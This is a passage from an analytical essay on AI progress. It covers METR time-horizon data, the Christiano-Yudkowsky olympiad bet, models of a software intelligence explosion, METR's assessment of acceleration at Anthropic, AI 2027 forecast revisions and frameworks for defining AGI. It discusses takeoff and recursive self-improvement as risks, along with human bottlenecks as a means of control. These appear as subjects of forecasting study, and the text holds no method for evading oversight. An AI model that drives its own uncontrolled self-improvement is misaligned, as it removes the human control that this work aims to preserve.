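Later models have made Mythos Preview look less like an isolated case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two November models as the same underlying system, with extra safeguards in Fable so that anyone can use it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that trend was already the steeper of the two. There are too few new models to tell whether this is another jump, another change of pace or a curve that has been bending upwards all along.

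METR's figures look more regular. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. Another year at this pace would raise the time horizon to 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, without a jump from any single model.

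Models are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so all six score zero on a pass-or-fail count. When graded against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on the capabilities index. If a model soon passes, an employer who kept only the pass-or-fail results will see a jump that the grades would have let them anticipate.

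### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to test their views by betting on events that both could check. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six hard problems over two days. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them, and set rules for deciding which problem was hardest. A silver or bronze medal would count for neither side.

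Christiano also said in advance how the result would change his views. If an AI won gold, he might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. If it won without solving the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less. Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit from a gold because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, the same onlooker would favour Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1, because both men had thought that result more likely.

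Christiano lost in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Neither solved the hardest. A commenter on the original post first doubted that the result met the exact terms, but later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

Christiano's loss is weaker evidence about takeoff than his promised update from 30% to 50% suggests. An update that large requires thinking gold about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that isn't. Christiano reasoned that an early win would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than the gradual growth of models does. But he also called the bet mostly a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested much in machine theorem-proving, and there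 was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there was weak evidence about crowded fields, where he expected progress to be smooth. He later agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither man had thought about the bet very carefully.

The terms were also lopsided. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but found none that would be settled before "the end of days". Yudkowsky did name outcomes that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling over four years before the world ends, but none could count against him soon. One commenter, who sided with Yudkowsky for different reasons, thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16%.

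The 2025 result also depended on that year's problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved five problems rated from 5 to 25 and missed one rated 50, a rating that only two other problems had reached since 2000. An olympiad normally has two hard problems, but this one had only one. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a national contest that spring. The year before, Google's AlphaProof had won silver by solving four of six olympiad problems, including one rated 40. So the medal improved from silver to gold even though the hardest problem solved was easier than the year before. Epoch AI concludes that the real advance was in reliability, because the models had only one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

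If one of the five solved problems had been as hard as usual, the same models might have won silver, and Christiano would have won the bet even though AI would have been just as capable. A medal boundary is useful for settling a bet, but it leaves out most of the evidence about how fast the models were improving. The problem that the 2025 models failed to solve is already a poor guide to today's limits, since Anthropic reports that its November 2026 models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checked form in 30 hours.

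### Whether takeoff has started

Some people object that none of this tests the theories of takeoff, because takeoff has not begun. World output has shown nothing like the doublings in Christiano's test, and the predictions about hard and soft takeoff concern systems far more capable than the ones on these charts. On this view, both sides would expect a smooth curve up to a 27-hour task, and their predictions would diverge only later.

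One reply is that takeoff may have already started, with no identifiable starting date. Current models can do things that many people once thought would require AGI, such as research-level mathematics, yet they fail at work that an ordinary employee can do. MIRI predicted this mix of abilities, which leaves no clear moment of reaching human level to wait for.

Smooth progress so far is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he predicted little about the years before powerful AI. Christiano's forecasts do cover those years, so they can be tested. He expected companies to invest heavily in AI well before it transformed the economy, and they have. If investment on this scale was twice as likely on Christiano's view as on Yudkowsky's, it cancels the one bit of evidence Christiano lost on the olympiad.

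The capability record matters for planning, whichever theory is right. It includes at least one probable change of pace, in 2024, and at least one jump equal to several months of progress in a dangerous skill, in April 2026. Both were far smaller than the overnight leap in early hard-takeoff stories, but large enough to make a safety plan outdated if companies or governments revise it only once a year. The measurement most relevant to the disputed part of the theories is how much AI speeds up the work of building better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are already advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025.

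## Does AI-run AI research have a tipping point?

If AI makes AI research twice as fast, research might settle at the new speed, or it might keep speeding up because each system helps to build a better one. The second possibility is the modern form of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on a quantity that researchers can define exactly but have trouble measuring.

### The feedback loop

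Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research, from choosing a question to training the next system. They set aside better chips, which are slow to manufacture, and consider only software: network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

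The returns to software research, written *r*, show which effect is stronger. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is all the research effort so far, both starting at 1, then

A = E^r

To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce now gets through that work twice as fast, because its software is twice as efficient and it has the same chips. Dividing the work by the speed gives

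length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 5.8 months | 4.5 months | 52 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
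| 0.95 | 1.04 | 6.2 months | 8.3 months | 71 months |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 7.6 months | 48 months | 210 months |

At *r* = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would take only about 20 months. That can't happen in reality, so some limit outside the formula must end the process. At *r* = 0.75 progress continues but keeps slowing. So *r* = 1 is a tipping point in the strict sense, even though everything in the model changes smoothly.

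The tipping point is less useful for planning than it looks. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 52 months at *r* = 1.05 and 71 months at *r* = 0.95. The time differs much more between *r* = 1.05 and *r* = 2, although both values are above the tipping point.

The starting speed matters too. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If that shortened the first doubling to one month, ten doublings would take 35 months even at *r* = 0.75. A loop that is slowing down can therefore produce more progress in three years than an explosive loop that started slowly.

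### Estimating r, and what the estimate leaves out

If research effort grows at a steady rate, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson estimated efficiency growth from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They found that software efficiency probably grows faster than effort, so *r* is probably above 1.

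The answer depends on how people count effort. Suppose efficiency triples every year, which is 1.58 doublings. If effort grows 2.5-fold, or 1.32 doublings, *r* is 1.2. If effort actually grows fourfold, or two doublings, *r* is 0.79. Counting researchers but not the chips they use for experiments could easily produce an error of that size.

Chips are also the most serious obstacle to the loop. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests at once. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

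pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If the chips are fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the pace by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, and the tipping point moves from *r* = 1 to about *r* = 1.8. At *r* = 2 the loop is still explosive, but the infinite series of doublings takes nearly 15 years instead of 20 months.

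Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If that compute fell as fast as software improved, the same chips could run twice as many experiments after each doubling, and the tipping point would return to 1. The argument about chips therefore depends on how much each software improvement reduces the compute needed for experiments.

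Training time sets another limit. If every doubling needs a new model that takes three months to train, then at *r* = 2 the loop stops accelerating after the third doubling. Software would still become sixteen times as efficient every year. Developers could avoid this limit by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but each model would then improve less.

*r* should also fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow. If it stayed at 2 for five doublings and then dropped to 0.75, software would become 32 times as efficient in 17 months, and then progress would slow. Because an explosion could end early, someone planning for one needs to know how far it could go as well as whether it could start.

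### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

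METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team was not unanimous.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The best models also already score near the maximum on Anthropic's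 benchmarks.

Unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting change in pace from a single jump. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The models released only to staff since then make that reading hard to defend. METR saw the scores for these models but did not test the models itself.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no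 obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for the feedback loop, and one of those that readers most have to take on trust.

METR's figure does not measure *r*, because Eth and Davidson's formula applies only once AI does all the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. While AI is taking over a growing share of the work, research can speed up even if *r* is below 1 and the feedback loop would fade after full automation.

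Anthropic's risk reports show how a two-way split can hide this stage. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and objected that its argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators. The public wording was true of that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

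### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

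Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be to double overall progress in AI capability. Capability depends on software and the computing power used in training. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the company adds no computing power for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Allowing for easy ideas running out sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times, though she calls this very uncertain.

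In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Kwa (2026) gives a lower estimate based on code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good as it used to be, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

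Tadepalli questions Cotra's assumption about experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power to test their extra ideas. In Greenblatt's equation, making software progress three times as fast takes about 7.4 times the labour if computing power stays fixed, but only three times if computing power also triples. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about computing power for training doesn't settle the matter, because experiments use a separate allocation.

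The forecast depends on how much of the acceleration comes from software and how much from chips. Software improvements can feed back into research at no extra cost, but somebody has to buy more chips. An acceleration that depends heavily on new chips will slow when the budget or the supply runs out, and governments could limit it by restricting computing power for research.

A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a series of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, gives a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. No company has doubled its pace twice. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it benefited late from the same training method, though coding agents got the credit. Scores from Anthropic's internal models can't rule this out, since a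 late change in method would also produce a lasting increase in pace. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers somewhat supports the idea. METR may have seen evidence against it, but any such evidence is redacted.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario also contained many specific predictions about earlier months, so the group could check how closely events were following it.

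In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared fifteen quantitative predictions from the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. It estimated how fast progress had been on each, and the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but the scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, and the actual lead was closer to zero to two months.

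The results varied considerably by measure. The scenario predicted that AI would rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace by one comparison and 0.66 times by another, because the chart originally published with the scenario contained an error. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers at the start of 2025, after a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when allowed to use the AI tools of that time.

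At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, it moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65% figure depends partly on the group's choice to average by category, which kept the seven of fifteen predictions about computing power from dominating. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, which would have put the start of takeoff around May 2027, before adjusting for slower growth.

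The next large revision went the other way, toward earlier dates. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By that point, as the paper defines it, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the forecasters, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

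METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. If Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times its former level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times that level. That was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. The group then tried several ways of forecasting when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

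| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| A straight line through recent gains in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| The rising speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

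The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use information from Anthropic, and the earliest date comes from assuming that METR's estimate is right. The same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 1.24 if Anthropic's true pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.6 if it is 3 times the old one. When the group also required its model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions moved later, because the recent growth then looked slower.

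When a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The group mainly changed the model's forecasts, but did not firmly establish which part of the model had failed. Both revisions were reasonable responses to new evidence. The first used fifteen predictions about several companies and kinds of progress, whereas the second relied mostly on one assessment of one company. The most striking date in the record therefore has the narrowest support, but planners who wait for broader evidence may not have it until after that date.

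### Reasons to expect a weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, and that AI companies may need better AI just to keep up their current pace.

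Suppose the loop has only a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each unit of improvement from people and new chips then leads to another 0.2 units, those lead to 0.04, and so on, for a total approaching 1.25. AI adds a quarter to progress, but progress dies out if people stop contributing. At full strength, each unit would produce another whole unit, and this chain of improvements would never end.

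Naam, writing in September, also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment has weakened that part of his case, but a doubling in pace is not yet runaway acceleration, and his argument about rising costs still applies. The loop's strength should rise from its current level as AI takes over more of the research. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to seem godlike by 2040 with or without an explosion.

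Narayanan expects a different limit. He thinks people can hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but the work between those tasks is hard to formalise and will stay with people. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers, and he says the benefits to their software's users remain unclear. He expects no sudden change even when AI can do every separate research task.

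How much a human bottleneck slows research depends on the share of the work people still do. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, research goes ten times as fast. If the human share falls to 1%, it goes a hundred times as fast. Research can therefore speed up a great deal even if the bottleneck lasts, and automating the last few percent can add more speed than all the automation before it. Narayanan also considers the bottleneck essential for human control, and thinks that fully closed research loops would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

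In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra proposes measuring the human contribution to AI research by how much progress on relevant benchmarks would slow if the leading company dismissed all its technical staff. Until AI can make any progress alone, the slowdown would be 100%. She counts AI research as fully automated when the slowdown would be less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. A planner would learn more from the percentage than from the label "fully automated".

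*AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) starts from the AI Futures Project's model and changes how it treats research judgment. Researchers need to know whether an idea that works in a small experiment will also work in a large one, which Bodkin calls transfer, and whether a better score means a more valuable model, which he calls validity. AI can practise judging transfer by running experiments and checking the results, but validity may only become clear after people have used the model in the real world.

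He measures progress in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far people differ from the average. For a normally distributed skill, three standard deviations separate an average researcher from roughly the best one in 740. If AI's judgment of validity improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace, his model predicts AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If it improves by half a standard deviation, the date is 20 months later, in February 2029. Neither rate comes from a direct measurement of validity.

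### What would tell the forecasts apart

If the loop is compounding, Anthropic's pace should keep rising through the first half of 2027 without a matching increase in its research computing power. If the pace rose only because the company adopted reasoning models late, it should stay at about the new level. A steady pace would count against an explosion but not rule out a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, because the AI Futures Project's straight-line forecast assumes no further acceleration.

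OpenAI and Google also have capable coding agents, so if agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, both companies should also have accelerated by more than reasoning models explain. If they haven't, the explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* becomes more likely. Testing Tadepalli's objection requires a record of how much computing power Anthropic's researchers used for experiments each month. The company could give this to an evaluator without publishing it.

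Direct measurements of researchers' productivity would also help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that knowing the size of the speed-up could change minds on both sides, and recommends asking employees who understand exactly what they are estimating. Old results are a poor guide because the tools change. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seemed to speed up the kind of programmers whom earlier models had slowed down. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also watches benchmarks, revenue and the price of computing power. Revenue is the least helpful for judging the loop, since a model can sell well without being good at building its successor.

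To test Bodkin's assumption, an evaluator could ask AI systems and experienced researchers to choose between proposed projects, then see which choices led to better models in actual use. This might take a year, which is too long for anyone who thinks his earlier date is plausible.

Even good data may not reveal *r* in time. The second doubling takes 4.2 months at *r* = 2 and 7.6 months at *r* = 0.75, which is 1.8 times as long. The top of METR's confidence interval is 1.9 times the bottom, before allowing for other ways of analysing the scores. With measurements that rough, an evaluator could easily fail to tell an explosive loop from a fading one during the first two doublings, which at *r* = 2 take up half of the 20 months.

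## Is general intelligence a line that AI systems cross?

An AI could do excellent AI research and still forget everything a customer told it last week. Power and generality are separate properties, but in many arguments about risk, people treat the arrival of AGI as the point at which a system has both.

### What the old contrast got right

When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it could not play draughts or book a flight. Knowing that it was narrow was enough to predict that it would be useless outside chess. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, researchers adopted the term "AGI" partly in reaction to projects such as Deep Blue. Dividing AI into narrow and general suited that period because existing programs were all clearly narrow, so nobody had to say exactly where general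 intelligence began.

The contrast between narrow AI and AGI encouraged people to expect that narrow systems would do limited harm, so serious danger and upheaval would come only with AGI, and that they would recognise AGI when it came.

The first expectation has already partly failed. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* points out that AI was helping chemists design molecules and disrupting school assessment while experts still disagreed about whether AGI was near. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could create pathogens able to cause a pandemic, one that could run a multi-stage attack on an energy grid, and one that could do all of AI research without people. A planner who waits for AGI could miss any of them. Yudkowsky and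 Soares avoid this mistake by setting their threshold at the ability to defeat humanity, whatever the system is called.

The second expectation has fared worse. On 6 September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

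The consultancy Forrester then agreed with Huang's conclusion but not his reasoning. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies a definition the firm had published a year earlier, which requires a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build software tools. Astra barely met the learning requirement, because it lost whatever it had learned when a session ended. Earlier in 2026, Todd had argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that the models then available were not AGI, because they were superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. Neither Todd nor Forrester disputes that the models' abilities are uneven, but they disagree about how uneven a system can be and still count as AGI.

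The definition has also changed. According to Science News, it first covered anything a person could do, including fixing a car, then anything a person could do at a computer, and more recently most of the economically valuable tasks a person could do at a computer. Forrester complains that critics have instead raised the standard towards superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

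### Levels of performance and breadth

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a group at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single line with separate measures of performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. They rated performance by percentile among adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with fluent, literate adults.

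| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

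A general system's level is the standard it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. In September 2023 the best chatbots wrote short essays at level 2 but did most other things at level 1, so they counted as "Emerging AGI". The scheme also explains some earlier disagreements, because people were using "AGI" for different levels. Morris and colleagues place the claim that 2023 chatbots were already AGI at level 1, several well-known academic definitions at level 2, and OpenAI's definition ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work") at level 4.

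The scheme doesn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", and that choice can change a system's rating. A system might reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks, fall between the 50th and 90th on 25%, and fall below the 50th on the remaining 15%. If "most" means over half, this system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 80%, the system is Competent, and if it means at least 90%, the system is only Emerging.

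Generality still has only two values in the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) they proposed five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. A later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing tests still don't cover the full range of human cognition and rarely compare AI with people robustly. Without tests that do both, evaluators have little evidence for assigning a system to a level, even if the levels are well designed.

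The levels are most useful in thinking about risk for linking different dangers to different stages. Morris and colleagues expected misuse by people to dominate at the lower levels, job losses to become serious at Expert level, and most existential risk to appear at the top two. They warned that the order in which a system gains skills may matter. A system that understands chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics could be dangerous at a modest overall level. They treated autonomy separately from capability, since a company can build a very capable system and let it act only as a consultant.

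### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues went further and measured AGI as a percentage. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists based on more than a century of test results. The abilities are grouped into ten domains, each worth ten percentage points.

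| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests are often simple. To check long-term storage, for example, an evaluator might ask the system to recall the ending of a story from the day before. In August 2026 the project's page, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only these two models, so the published scores don't cover a year of rapid progress.

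The total and the individual scores lead to different forecasts. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, the total would reach 100 in early 2029. But the score for long-term storage did not rise, so extrapolating from it gives no date.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because it lets strength in one domain hide the complete absence of another. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero because its long-term storage score is zero. But a geometric mean can also make a small improvement look like a large one. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 1 out of 10, its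 geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%, while its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%.

Developers can also work around a missing ability. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of its earlier work each time it starts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But a workaround made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar games that people find easy. Earlier frontier models had scored about 1%. According to Forrester, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' supporting software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved the model's memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the higher figure. That figure is more relevant to a company that wants to use the model, and the lower one to someone who wants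 to know what the model can do unaided.

This definition requires parity in every domain, so the systems that researchers tested in 2025 were not AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades rival families of definitions and gives this approach high marks for naming a precise comparison group. It also finds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies, a gap that matters for risk.

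If generality has a tipping point, it could plausibly come when AI systems gain lasting memory. Morris and colleagues suggest that the ability to learn new skills could speed up progress to the next level. A model that kept what it learned on every job could improve wherever companies used it, and its copies might share what they learn. So far this is a conjecture about one ability, and it gives no reason to expect the other nine to change abruptly.

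### How far one scale can go

The best evidence for treating generality as a single quantity is that scores on different tests rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which the abilities of many AI systems were highly correlated with the computing power used to pre-train them. If a new model is much better at law questions than one from three years ago, it is probably much better at physics too. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this pattern.

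Scores in different subjects are less correlated among models of similar strength. Suppose a model's score in each subject is its general ability plus an independent subject-specific strength or weakness, which has a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, old and new, the correlation between two subjects is 400 ÷ (400 + 25), or 0.94. Among the few best models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The correlation would then be 9 ÷ (9 + 25), or 0.26, even though scores still depend on general ability in the same way.

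The real figures fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their overall scores implied. The software advantage persisted across most generations. The gap in mathematics may be closing, and was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These scores compare models only with one another, so a low mathematics score does not show that Claude is worse at mathematics than at software by human standards.

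Models with similar index scores can differ in how useful they are for real work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the index, but they were 17 points apart in Hong's trial on Epoch AI's own tasks. In the same trial, two Claude models analysed a data centre to a contractor's standard, but the models' research relied on first attempts and often missed the key findings. The trial covered one organisation's work, so the 17-point gap may not carry over to a law firm or a hospital.

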